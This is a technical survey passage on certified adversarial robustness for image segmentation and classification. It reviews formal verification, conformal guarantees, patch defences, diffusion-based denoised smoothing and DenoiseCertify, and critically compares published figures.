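Formal verification proves robustness by calculating what a network could output for any image in a given set. The set might contain every image that differs from a photograph by at most one grey level in each pixel. The verifier passes the whole set through the network layer by layer and ends with a set that contains every possible output. If one class has the highest score at a pixel throughout this final set, the network gives that pixel the same label for every image in the original set.

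The simplest way to represent such a set is to keep a lower and an upper limit for each value, but this ignores how the values depend on each other. Suppose x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, and a layer computes a = x − y and b = y − x, which both range from −1 to 1. Using only these limits, a verifier can establish only that a + b is between −2 and 2, when in fact it is always 0. Over many layers, such errors grow until nearly every class seems possible at every pixel.

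*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) extended a more precise representation, called ImageStar, to segmentation. Tran, Bak and colleagues had introduced it a year earlier for networks that classify images. An ImageStar describes a set of images as one central image plus a weighted sum of other images, with linear limits on the weights. In the example above, it would express both a and b in terms of x and y, so the verifier would find that their sum is 0.

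Convolutions and average pooling are linear, so they map one ImageStar exactly to another. The ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, is harder to handle. If a value is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, the ReLU is still linear over the set. If the value could have either sign, the ReLU bends the set. An exact method splits the set in two where it bends, so k such values can produce up to 2ᵏ pieces. An approximate method encloses the bent set in a slightly larger one with straight sides. This is faster and still sound, but the larger set contains values that no real image produces.

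The verifier solves linear programs, which are optimization problems with linear constraints, to find out which values can change sign. Large networks have so many of these values that solving the programs can take up most of the verification time. In relaxed reachability, the user chooses what share of the programs to solve, and the verifier uses faster but looser estimates for the rest. The proofs remain valid, but the verifier may prove fewer pixels robust.

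For each pixel, the verifier produces a list of the classes that could have the highest score. If the list contains only the original class, the pixel is robust. If it contains several, the result is "unknown", because the extra classes may come from the approximation. This guarantee is stronger than any other in this section because it covers every perturbation in the set with certainty, identifies the robust pixels, and applies to the unmodified network.

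### What size of network can verifiers handle?

Researchers have verified only very small segmentation networks in this way. Tran and colleagues tested theirs on datasets such as M2NIST, whose images contain a few handwritten digits. *Benchmark: Formal Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Pal, Lee and Johnson, 2023) proposed eight networks as a common test for verification tools. Three segment single digits in 28 by 28 pixel images, and the other five segment up to three digits in 64 by 84 pixel images. A full-size Cityscapes image has more than 1,000 times as many input values as the larger of these.

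The perturbations were also small. In Pal and colleagues' sample results, the attacker could darken between one and five bright pixels by one grey level each. Even with five pixels, the perturbation has a norm of less than 0.01, while SegCertify's usual radius is 0.17. VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a documentation page for the verification tool NNV, gives a more demanding example. It allows every pixel of a 64 by 84 image to change by 0.005, about 1.3 grey levels, and solves only some of the linear programs to keep the calculation manageable.

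Research groups have compared their verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Massena and colleagues, citing the 2022 report, note that the competition's segmentation networks had fewer than a million parameters. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* reports that NNV and α,β-CROWN, another prominent tool, both ran out of memory on three larger segmentation networks, which had 5.5 to 14.8 million parameters. The computer had 512 GB of memory, plus 48 GB on its graphics card.

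The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its architecture and the size of the perturbation as well as its number of parameters, so there is no fixed parameter limit. Kouvaros and colleagues (2023) verified a network with millions of parameters that detects key points for estimating an aircraft's position and orientation, although this is not a segmentation task. Developers can also design a network to be easier to verify. Tran and colleagues recommend average pooling to shrink the image inside the network, transposed convolution (a learned linear operation) to enlarge it again, and as few ReLU layers as possible. In their tests on images of digits, such networks were accurate, more robust and easier to verify, but no one has shown that these design choices are enough for a street scene.

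### Conformal guarantees

When a network is too large to analyse exactly, one can still run it on many perturbed images and measure how much its scores change. Conformal inference is a statistical method that turns such a sample into a guarantee about new draws. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* applies it to segmentation. The simplest version has five steps.

1. Draw a set of random perturbations of the image, run the network on each, and record the average of every score and its largest deviation from that average.
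2. Draw m fresh perturbations from the same distribution. For each one, divide every score's deviation by the largest deviation from step 1, and keep only the largest of these ratios over the whole image.
3. Sort the m ratios and choose one near the top as a cut-off, for instance the second largest.
4. Give each score a range around its average, equal to the deviation from step 1 multiplied by the cut-off.
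5. Certify a pixel if the range for its original class lies entirely above the ranges for all other classes.

Step 2 reduces the whole image to one number per perturbation. If that number is below the cut-off, every score is within its range and every certified pixel has its original label. The method therefore avoids the multiple-testing correction that SegCertify needs for its two million separate tests.

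With m = 8,000 and the second-largest ratio as the cut-off, the guarantee has 99.9% coverage and 99.7% confidence. Coverage means that if a new perturbation is drawn from the same distribution, there is at least a 99.9% chance that all certified pixels keep their labels. The confidence level accounts for the possibility that the sample in step 2 could be unrepresentative. The cut-off is too low only if at most one of the 8,000 draws falls among the most extreme 0.1% of the distribution. On average eight would, and the chance of one or none is 0.3%.

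Straight ranges like these ignore that scores tend to move together, so they can be much wider than necessary. An earlier paper from the same group, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025), trained a small network to imitate the large one, verified the small one formally, and used conformal inference only for the difference between the two. The newer method needs no extra network. It forms the convex hull of the outputs from step 1 (the smallest convex shape that contains them all), then uses conformal inference to bound how far new outputs can lie from this hull. In a check with a million random perturbations of one street image, the ranges were about twice as wide as the range of scores that actually occurred.

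### Random perturbations and chosen ones

For Cityscapes, the researchers used an HRNetV2 with 66 million parameters and drew perturbations uniformly from an l2 ball. They used the simple version, with 921 draws and a coverage of 99%, because it worked as well there as the convex hull. The table compares the share of pixels left without a certificate against published results for the two smoothing methods.

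| Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.07% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.08% |

The conformal method's figures describe a weaker guarantee than SegCertify's, so its large apparent advantage is not a like-for-like comparison. If SegCertify's sampled estimates are right, its certificate holds for every perturbation within the radius, including the one an attacker would choose. A conformal certificate covers a perturbation drawn at random. Even if the sample is perfectly representative, up to 1% of the perturbations in the ball may change certified labels, and an attacker could use any of these.

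In a space with this many dimensions, even a much smaller permitted share would not help. A network might miss a pedestrian whenever the image moves by 1% of the radius in one particular direction, which an attacker can choose. But a random perturbation of a full-size Cityscapes image divides its norm among 6.3 million values, and typically moves only 0.04% of the radius in any given direction. Reaching 1% would take a draw 25 standard deviations from the mean, which will never happen in practice. The network would therefore find the pedestrian in all 921 draws, and the method would certify that result.

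SegCertify would abstain in this case. The Gaussian noise it adds is much longer than the radius it certifies, and nearly half of the noisy copies would fall on the wrong side of such a close boundary.

This probably explains why the conformal figures barely change when the radius increases fivefold. They show that random perturbations of this size hardly affect the network, as one would expect from Xie and colleagues' finding that an attack became harmless once they shuffled its rows and columns. A conformal guarantee can still be useful for sensor noise or changes in lighting, if the chosen distribution resembles the real variation. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee differs from smoothing's. They propose a variant, robust conformal inference, that would also hold for other distributions of perturbations, but leave it to future work.

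### Defending against patches

An attacker who cannot alter the image file may still put a printed patch in front of the camera. A patch covers only a small part of the image but can completely change the pixels there. A patch covering 0.5% of a full-size Cityscapes image can create a perturbation with an l2 norm of up to 177, about 1,000 times SegCertify's usual radius. A useful certificate therefore has to limit the area of the change instead of its norm.

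Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, introduced the first certificates against patch attacks for segmentation, as far as they know. Their method, demasked smoothing, hides parts of the image, fills the gaps with a generative inpainting model, and segments the result. It works with any segmentation network without retraining.

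The stronger of its two versions, called recovery, gives the right label even when a patch is present. It divides the image into vertical strips as wide as the largest patch it should withstand, and makes five masked copies. The first copy shows strips 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second shows strips 2, 7, 12 and so on, so each strip is visible in exactly one copy. The inpainting model fills in the hidden strips in all five copies, the network segments them, and each pixel gets the label with the most votes.

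A patch is no wider than a strip, so it can touch at most two neighbouring strips and affect at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel, at least three will still agree after any such attack, so the label stays the same. A pixel with four matching votes gets no certificate, because an attacker might change two of the four. The guarantee has no sampling error, but it holds only for a single patch up to the chosen size. Two patches in different places could affect four of the five copies.

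Recovery is difficult because each copy shows only a fifth of the image and the inpainting model has to fill in the rest. Detection, the weaker version, hides much less. It moves a single masked column across the image in steps small enough that any patch is completely covered in at least one position. The method outputs the network's ordinary segmentation and raises an alert at every pixel where a masked copy gets a different label. If all the masked copies agree with the original segmentation on a clean image, any patch that changes a pixel's label will trigger an alert at that pixel, because the copy that hides the patch still gets the old label.

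The table shows the results with vertical masks. The last column gives the share of pixels that are both correct and certified.

| Version | Dataset and network | Patch size | mIoU without attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ADE20K, BEiT-B | 1% | 0.53 | 64% |
| Detection | COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | 1% | 0.38 | 47% |
| Recovery | ADE20K, BEiT-B | 0.5% | 0.25 | 46% |
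| Recovery | COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | 0.5% | 0.22 | 30% |

Recovery more than halves the mIoU of BEiT-B, a transformer, even without an attack. Detection leaves the segmentation unchanged but raises false alerts on about 20% of the correctly labelled pixels in clean images. An attacker can also trigger alerts on purpose, so a system that relies on detection needs a safe response to them.

Large regions again account for most of the certified pixels. With recovery on ADE20K, the certified share of a class's pixels averaged 13% over all classes, but 41% for classes such as road, building and sky that usually fill a large part of the image. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no method can recover a small object that a patch covers completely. Vertical strips also certified more pixels on ADE20K than horizontal ones, 46% compared with 32%. Yatsura and colleagues suggest this is because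 a vertical strip usually crosses the horizon and so includes a piece of most large background objects.

The method needs inpainting to fill the masked parts of the image. Yatsura and colleagues also adapted an older defence for classifiers, which masks all but one strip of the image at a time. When the network segmented these masked images directly, the mIoU on 200 ADE20K images was below 0.01. Inpainting raised it to 0.09, and their own masks raised it further to 0.19.

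The inpainting model in these experiments, ZITS, is built on a transformer. The proof does not depend on how the gaps are filled, so a diffusion model could replace ZITS. But diffusion models normally start from random noise, and the proof requires identical masked images to give identical segmentations. The developer would have to fix the random numbers in advance so that a patch could not affect the masked copies that hide it.

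## How can a diffusion model be part of a certificate?

The randomized smoothing theorem covers any base model, even one that makes random choices of its own, as long as those choices are independent of the noise added to the image. The developer therefore doesn't need to fix a diffusion model's random numbers. Because the theorem allows any base model, *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) could certify ordinary image classifiers without retraining them.

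### A denoiser and a classifier as one base model

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Salman and colleagues first pass each image through a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one. For each vote, the method adds Gaussian noise to the image, runs the denoiser, and gives the result to the classifier. The denoiser and classifier together map a noisy image to a label, so they count as a single base model. If this model returns one class with probability p, the radius is still σ × Φ⁻¹(p). The original classifier is still just as easy to fool when used alone.

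The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, and the developer can generate as much of that as training requires. It doesn't have to find or remove the attacker's perturbation, which would be very hard. A poor denoiser lowers the vote share, so the radius shrinks or the method abstains, but any certificate the method returns is still valid.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. The usual training objective is the mean squared error between the denoised and clean pixels. They also tried a "stability" objective, which trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. Stability worked better on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. The table shows the share of ImageNet images that were both correctly classified and certified, using ResNet-50, a standard classifier.

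| Radius | No denoiser | Custom denoiser | Noise-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 33% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 6% | 29% |

The denoiser helped a lot at small radii, but training the classifier on noise still worked much better. The method was attractive mainly because it could certify an existing classifier without changing it. Salman and colleagues trained the denoisers in the table with full access to the classifier, including its gradients. When they trained the denoiser with other classifiers as stand-ins, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell only from 33% to 31%. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose networks they could query but not inspect.

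### Certificates for invented content

The guarantee holds even if the denoiser adds content that was not in the image. An extreme example is a denoiser that ignores its input and always returns the same photograph of a cat. The classifier then labels every noisy copy of every image "cat", and with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, every certificate has a radius of 0.95. The certificates are valid because no perturbation can change the label, but nearly all the labels are wrong.

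A trained denoiser can do something similar to a particular image. Suppose heavy noise hides the details that distinguish a fox in the image from a dog, and the denoiser fills in a dog's face on 90% of the noisy copies because its training data contained far more dogs. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed model certifies "dog" with a radius of 0.64. In a street scene, a denoiser could similarly replace a distant pedestrian with road.

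*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. The method does poorly at high noise levels, and the paper suggests this may be because the model adds content that wasn't in the original image.

### Matching the noise level to a diffusion step

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into noise. Each step of this forward process shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. After some number of steps, the image is

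x_t = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε,

where x is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and a is the share of the signal variance that remains. The value of a falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when almost nothing of the image is left. In training, the network receives x_t and the step number and learns to predict ε. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image.

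Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so its noisy copies have the form x + σ × ε. To compare the two, divide x_t by √a, which gives x + √((1 − a)/a) × ε. The two images match when

(1 − a)/a = σ², or equivalently a = 1/(1 + σ²).

The developer therefore looks up the step with this value of a, multiplies the noisy copy by √a, and gives the model the result and the step number. For σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the formula gives a = 0.94, 0.80 and 0.50.

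Certificates usually assume pixel values from 0 to 1, while diffusion models take values from −1 to 1. Converting an image to the diffusion model's range doubles the noise, along with every difference between pixel values.

| σ for pixels from 0 to 1 | a without conversion | σ for pixels from −1 to 1 | a after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
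| 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

For example, a pixel with a value of 0.6 and a noise draw of 0.3 has a noisy value of 0.9. In the new range, the clean value is 0.2, the noise is 0.6 and the noisy value is 0.8. At σ = 0.25, the right step has a = 0.80, so the model should receive 0.8 × √0.80, or about 0.72.

A developer who forgets the conversion tells the model to expect half as much noise as the image contains. The certificates are still valid if the developer computes the radius from the true noise level, since the theorem allows any denoiser. But the model will probably leave much of the noise in the image, making the votes less reliable.

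Forgetting the conversion in the radius is more serious, because the certified radius is then twice as large as it should be. If σ refers to pixels from −1 to 1, the radius has to be halved before it can be compared with radii for pixels from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues describe making this correction, and their published figures make sense only if the listed noise levels refer to pixels from 0 to 1. They certify 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, which allow a radius of up to 0.80. If that σ referred to the wider range, the largest possible radius would be 0.40, which is below the 0.5 they report.

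### One estimate or many steps

To generate a picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps. At each step it estimates the clean image, blends this estimate with the current noisy image, and adds a little fresh noise. A multi-step denoiser does the same but starts from the noisy photograph, at the step that matches σ. One-shot denoising stops after the first estimate. If ε̂ is the predicted noise, the output is

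x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a) × ε̂) / √a.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of an ideal one-shot denoiser as the conditional mean of the clean image given the noisy one. This is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is. The denoiser returns the average because it is trained to minimize squared error, and the average has the lowest expected squared error. If a pixel is 0.2 with probability 70% and 0.8 with probability 30%, the best estimate is 0.38, although the pixel never has that value. One-shot images therefore look blurry. A multi-step denoiser instead returns one plausible image, with sharp details that may be wrong.

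The blurry average can still be better for a classifier. Suppose a noisy image shows a fox with probability 70% and a dog with probability 30%. A perfect sampler returns a fox 70% of the time and a dog 30%, so its animal matches the real one with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Always choosing the more probable animal is right 70% of the time. If the classifier recognises the average of the possible images as mostly fox, one-shot denoising comes close to this rule.

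Sampling also reduces the radius. If every noisy copy of a fox leaves the same uncertainty, sampling limits "fox" to about 70% of the votes, which gives a radius of 0.26 at σ = 0.5. If the classifier instead labels 95% of the averaged images "fox", the radius is 0.82.

Carlini and colleagues argue that one-shot denoising works better because the noisy image already contains all the information the denoiser has about the original, and the fresh noise added during multi-step denoising can only destroy some of it. In their examples at σ = 1.0, one-shot denoising produces blurred but mostly faithful images, while multi-step denoising produces realistic images that show something different from the original.

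*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) compares the certified accuracy of one-shot denoising with that of DensePure, a 2022 method that denoises in several steps and can repeat this for each noisy copy and take a vote. On 500 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, one-shot denoising certified 61.0%, a single run of DensePure 57.0%, and five runs with a vote 64.6%. These results fit the argument above, since voting over several samples is another way to find the most probable class. But the five runs took 52 minutes per image, compared with just under four for one-shot denoising, and at a radius of 1.0 they certified 38.4%, against 41.4% for one-shot denoising.

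Averaging also has a drawback, because it blurs the image and most classifiers were trained on sharp photographs. Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler, which takes many steps but adds no fresh noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, a Wide-ResNet trained only on that dataset classified 53.8% of images correctly after this sampler and 35.8% after one-shot denoising. For a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a much larger collection, the figures were 54.0% and 50.8%. The ResNet's larger gain suggests that much of its error on one-shot images came from their unfamiliar look. These figures measure accuracy on denoised images, without certification, and the sampler ran the diffusion model 35 times for each image.

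Blur may matter more in segmentation because the network has to locate boundaries. If the noise leaves the position of an edge uncertain, averaging over the possible positions produces a soft edge.

### How much did diffusion improve certified classification?

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined two published models without further training. The denoiser was a diffusion model with 552 million parameters. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) later used the same model for segmentation. The classifier was BEiT-large, a transformer with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on clean images. The table compares the combined models' certified accuracy on 1,000 test images with the best earlier figures that Carlini and colleagues list at each radius.

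| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| One-shot diffusion with BEiT-large | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The 14-point improvement at a radius of 0.5 was large for the field. Carlini and colleagues claim an advantage at all radii up to 2, but in their own table an earlier method is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. At 3.0, their method is 7 points behind according to their text and about 10 according to the table.

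They also investigated why the diffusion model is a better denoiser than the custom ones of Salman and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the ViT's accuracy was 60.1% when the diffusion model was trained only at that noise level, 68.1% when it was trained at three levels, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range used in ordinary diffusion training. Training at other noise levels apparently helps even when the denoiser is used at only one.

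The classifier also accounts for much of the certified accuracy. The next table gives figures for CIFAR-10, and its first four rows use the same diffusion model. "Fine-tuned" means that Carlini and colleagues trained the classifier further on denoised images.

| Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 images only | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| ViT, pretrained on extra images | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
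| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Best earlier method | 74.9% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |

With the plain Wide-ResNet, the diffusion method did worse than the best earlier method at every radius. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images, or replacing it with the pretrained ViT, added between 5 and 10 points.

Lei and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet. When they repeated the diffusion method with a smaller classifier of 81% clean accuracy, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 71.1% to 61.0%. At a radius of 1.0 it was 41.4%, below the best earlier method's 44.6%. So most of the 14-point improvement seems to depend on the stronger classifier. The diffusion model still made it possible to use that classifier without retraining it, which may be its most useful contribution.

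### Classification methods since 2023

If strong classifiers matter so much, combining diffusion with a classifier already trained for smoothing might do better. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tried this. It denoises each noisy copy, then makes several slightly noisy versions of the result and takes a vote over them. The paper reports raising the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. The starting figure is low, since Carlini and colleagues had already listed an earlier method at 39.8%. When Lei and colleagues reimplemented DiffSmooth with their own classifier, it reached only 28.2%. This doesn't disprove the original figure, because the classifiers differed, but 53.0% is weak evidence for the method itself until someone reproduces it.

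Lei and colleagues' own method, rRCM, has no separate denoiser. It adapts an idea from consistency models, which are related to diffusion models but generate an image in one step. In pre-training, the network receives the same image with the same noise pattern at two neighbouring strengths, and learns to give both versions similar internal representations. Repeating this over all strengths links a heavily noisy image to its clean original. Fine-tuning with class labels then turns the network into a classifier that needs only one pass per noisy copy.

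The table shows Lei and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with the time needed to certify one image. All rows use 10,000 noisy copies except the last, which uses 100,000.

| Method | Time | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot diffusion, smaller classifier | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| DiffSmooth, 15 votes per copy | 5 min 35 s | 62.2% | 36.4% | 28.2% | 21.6% |
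| rRCM-B | 6 s | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 1 min 41 s | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

rRCM is better and much faster than the diffusion methods in this comparison. It doesn't beat every published diffusion result, though, because the original combination with BEiT-large is still ahead at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. In effect, rRCM is a noise-trained classifier with a better training method. Its success suggests that running a diffusion model for every vote is not the only way to benefit from what diffusion research has learned about noise.

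Hedayatnia and colleagues kept the diffusion model and trained the classifier to cope with its mistakes. Substituting the forward process into the one-shot formula gives

x̂ = x + σ × (ε − ε̂),

so the error in the denoised image is the error in the predicted noise, multiplied by σ. The denoised images therefore drift further from ordinary photographs as the noise increases. For each training image, Hedayatnia and colleagues draw random noise, adjust it along the gradient so that the denoised image is more likely to fool the classifier, and train the classifier on the result.

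On ImageNet, the off-the-shelf classifier had a certified accuracy of 62% at a radius of 0.5 and 13% at 3.0. Fine-tuning it on ordinary denoised images raised these figures to 68% and 22%, and fine-tuning on the deliberately difficult ones raised them to 74% and 29%. The 29% is the most interesting result because diffusion denoising had been weak at large radii. But the test used only 100 images, so each figure has a margin of error of up to nine or ten points. The method's lead at all six radii makes a real improvement likely, though its size is uncertain.

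The results were different on smaller images. With a ResNet-110 classifier on CIFAR-10, methods without a denoiser had the highest certified accuracy at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, and Hedayatnia and colleagues' method had the highest at 0.75 and 1.0. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, methods without a denoiser led at radii below 1.0. A denoiser helps less when the classifier is small enough to train from scratch for smoothing.

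Diffusion denoising has nevertheless remained a standard component. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary by image but still builds its base classifiers on diffusion denoising. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a certificate without diffusion that is 9 to 12 times faster than the best diffusion methods on ImageNet. It had higher certified accuracy than every other method in the comparison except those that use diffusion.

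Another approach is to use the input image more than once. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from pure noise and guides the reverse process towards the input image over a series of steps. Each step reveals some noisy information about the image, so the certificate has to account for what all the steps reveal together. The method does this with tools from differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output can reveal about its input.

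Flow-matching models, a newer type of image generator, could also serve as denoisers. They learn a velocity that carries noise towards an image, and *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) shows that learning the ideal velocity is equivalent to learning an ideal denoiser at each moment of the process. They need a different formula for matching the noise level σ to a moment t. In a common version, the noisy image is (1 − t) × x + t × ε, so t = σ/(1 + σ), with σ measured in the model's own pixel range. Nobody seems to have published certified results with a flow model yet.

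### Purification without a certificate

Diffusion purification also adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and classifies the result, but it does this in the hope that the attacker's perturbation will disappear along with the noise. Nie and colleagues proposed it in 2022 and measured its robustness with existing attacks. Purification doesn't count votes over many noisy copies, so it has no estimate of p and no certified radius.

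Purification does have practical advantages. It needs only one or a few runs for a prediction, while a certificate needs thousands. Researchers can also test it against perturbations too large for smoothing to certify. For example, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by four grey levels gives an l2 norm of about 6, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet results above.

It is hard to know whether those tests are strong enough. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, has to compute gradients through many denoising steps with random noise in each. If the gradients are unreliable, the attack may fail even though a damaging perturbation exists. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this concern about the randomness of purification. One workaround is to run the real purifier on the image but compute the gradient as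 if the purifier returned its input unchanged.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) shows why such workarounds matter. It adds a blurring step before purification and attributes much of its higher accuracy under attack to operations that block the attacker's gradients. Blocking gradients doesn't remove the perturbations that would fool the classifier, and an attacker who approximates the blocked step may still find them. Earlier defences that processed the image first also looked robust until researchers tailored attacks to them. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purification by image compression, warns of the same problem.

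Attacks designed for diffusion purification have also lowered the robustness that earlier work reported for classifiers, according to *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026). The paper tested simpler defences on web-shop pages that AI agents read as images. With JPEG compression, the agent's accuracy was 40% when the attacker didn't know about the defence, but only 8% when the attacker did. With another simple transformation, accuracy fell from 40% to 12%. The test covered only 60 pages, but both drops are well outside the margin of error.

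## Does diffusion denoising improve certified segmentation of ordinary scenes?

Laousy and colleagues were the first to use a diffusion model in certified segmentation. Their method, DenoiseCertify (2023), cleans each noisy copy of an image with one-shot denoising, segments the result, and counts the votes as in SegCertify. They report that it raises certified pixel accuracy on Cityscapes and Pascal Context by an average of 21 percentage points.

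The denoiser clearly helps a network that was trained only on ordinary images. But the 21-point difference also reflects a change of segmentation network, and the comparison uses SegCertify at an image scale where it does unusually badly. If we accept the published radii as stated, SegCertify's best results are much better than DenoiseCertify's on Cityscapes, while DenoiseCertify does better on Pascal Context at the smaller radii.

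### How DenoiseCertify works

The method changes only how SegCertify obtains its votes. For each noisy copy, it does the following.

1. Add Gaussian noise at level σ and shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels, the only size the diffusion model accepts. (The paper does not settle which of these comes first, and the meaning of the certificate depends on it.)
2. Find the diffusion step that matches σ and call the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
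3. Enlarge the estimate to the chosen input scale and run the segmentation network on it.
4. Enlarge the network's output to full size and record one vote per pixel.

The guess, the binomial test and the multiple-testing correction are the same as before.

The denoiser is the 552-million-parameter diffusion model from the ImageNet classification experiments. Laousy and colleagues combined it with three segmentation networks: the HRNet from the SegCertify experiments, trained with noise at σ = 0.25; the HRNet trained only on ordinary images; and the ViT-Adapter, a transformer with about 570 million parameters, also trained only on ordinary images. They did not train any of these models further.

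One argument for denoising is that the denoiser reconstructs information the noise has destroyed, and so eases the known theoretical limits on randomized smoothing. This seems too strong. The denoiser and the segmentation network together form a base model, so any limit that holds for every base model still applies. The denoiser also can't determine whether a smudge in a particular image was a pedestrian. But it has learned what images usually look like from a large collection of photographs. A segmentation network trained on a smaller set of street scenes may have learned less about this, which is a good reason to expect denoising to help.

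### The published comparison

The evaluation used the same 100 images from each dataset as the SegCertify experiments, with 10 noisy copies of each image for the guess and 100 for the test. Setting τ = 0.75 gives radii of 0.17, 0.34 and 0.67 for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. All the networks in the table ran at full scale, and each cell lists certified accuracy, mIoU and the abstention rate.

| Method and network | σ | Cityscapes | Pascal Context |
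|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, noise-trained HRNet | 0.25 | 88%, 0.59, 11% | 55%, 0.22, 22% |
| | 0.5 | 34%, 0.06, 40% | 17%, 0.03, 41% |
| | 1.0 | 6%, 0.00, 31% | 8%, 0.00, 13% |
| DenoiseCertify, noise-trained HRNet | 0.25 | 70%, 0.32, 26% | 47%, 0.17, 27% |
| | 0.5 | 55%, 0.21, 41% | 42%, 0.15, 46% |
| | 1.0 | 36%, 0.09, 60% | 15%, 0.04, 77% |
| DenoiseCertify, ViT-Adapter | 0.25 | 77%, 0.41, 24% | 67%, 0.48, 28% |
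| | 0.5 | 65%, 0.28, 36% | 54%, 0.32, 40% |
| | 1.0 | 47%, 0.15, 53% | 28%, 0.15, 62% |

With the noise-trained HRNet, the denoiser lowers accuracy at σ = 0.25 and raises it at the two higher noise levels. Laousy and colleagues give two likely reasons for the loss. The network was trained on noise at that level, so it does best when the noise is still there, and shrinking the image to 256 by 256 pixels removes detail. They also say that DenoiseCertify outperforms SegCertify with the right segmentation network. At σ = 0.25, this is true on Pascal Context, where the ViT-Adapter reaches 67%, but not on Cityscapes. The highest figure they report there for any network and scale is 78%, ten points below SegCertify.

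At σ = 1.0 on Cityscapes, SegCertify abstains on 31% of pixels, while DenoiseCertify, with the same HRNet, abstains on 60%. But SegCertify labels only 6% of pixels correctly, and Laousy and colleagues observe that it gives large parts of the image a wrong class, which is usually less safe than abstaining.

With the ViT-Adapter on Cityscapes, accuracy and abstention add up to almost exactly 100%, and in two rows to 101%. Rounding may explain this, or the two rates may cover different sets of pixels, since the evaluation ignores some classes. Subtracting both from 100% therefore doesn't reliably give the share of wrong certified labels.

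### The same network with and without the denoiser

Laousy and colleagues ran the ordinary HRNet under smoothing at three input scales, with and without denoising the noisy images. This is the cleanest test of the denoiser because everything else stays fixed. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Input scale | σ | Cityscapes, noisy | Cityscapes, denoised | Pascal Context, noisy | Pascal Context, denoised |
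|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 34% | 78% | 18% | 45% |
| | 0.5 | 18% | 68% | 7% | 37% |
| | 1.0 | 18% | 46% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 48% | 74% | 34% | 56% |
| | 0.5 | 19% | 60% | 12% | 43% |
| | 1.0 | 17% | 32% | 3% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 18% | 58% | 31% | 47% |
| | 0.5 | 17% | 42% | 8% | 36% |
| | 1.0 | 1% | 24% | 1% | 10% |

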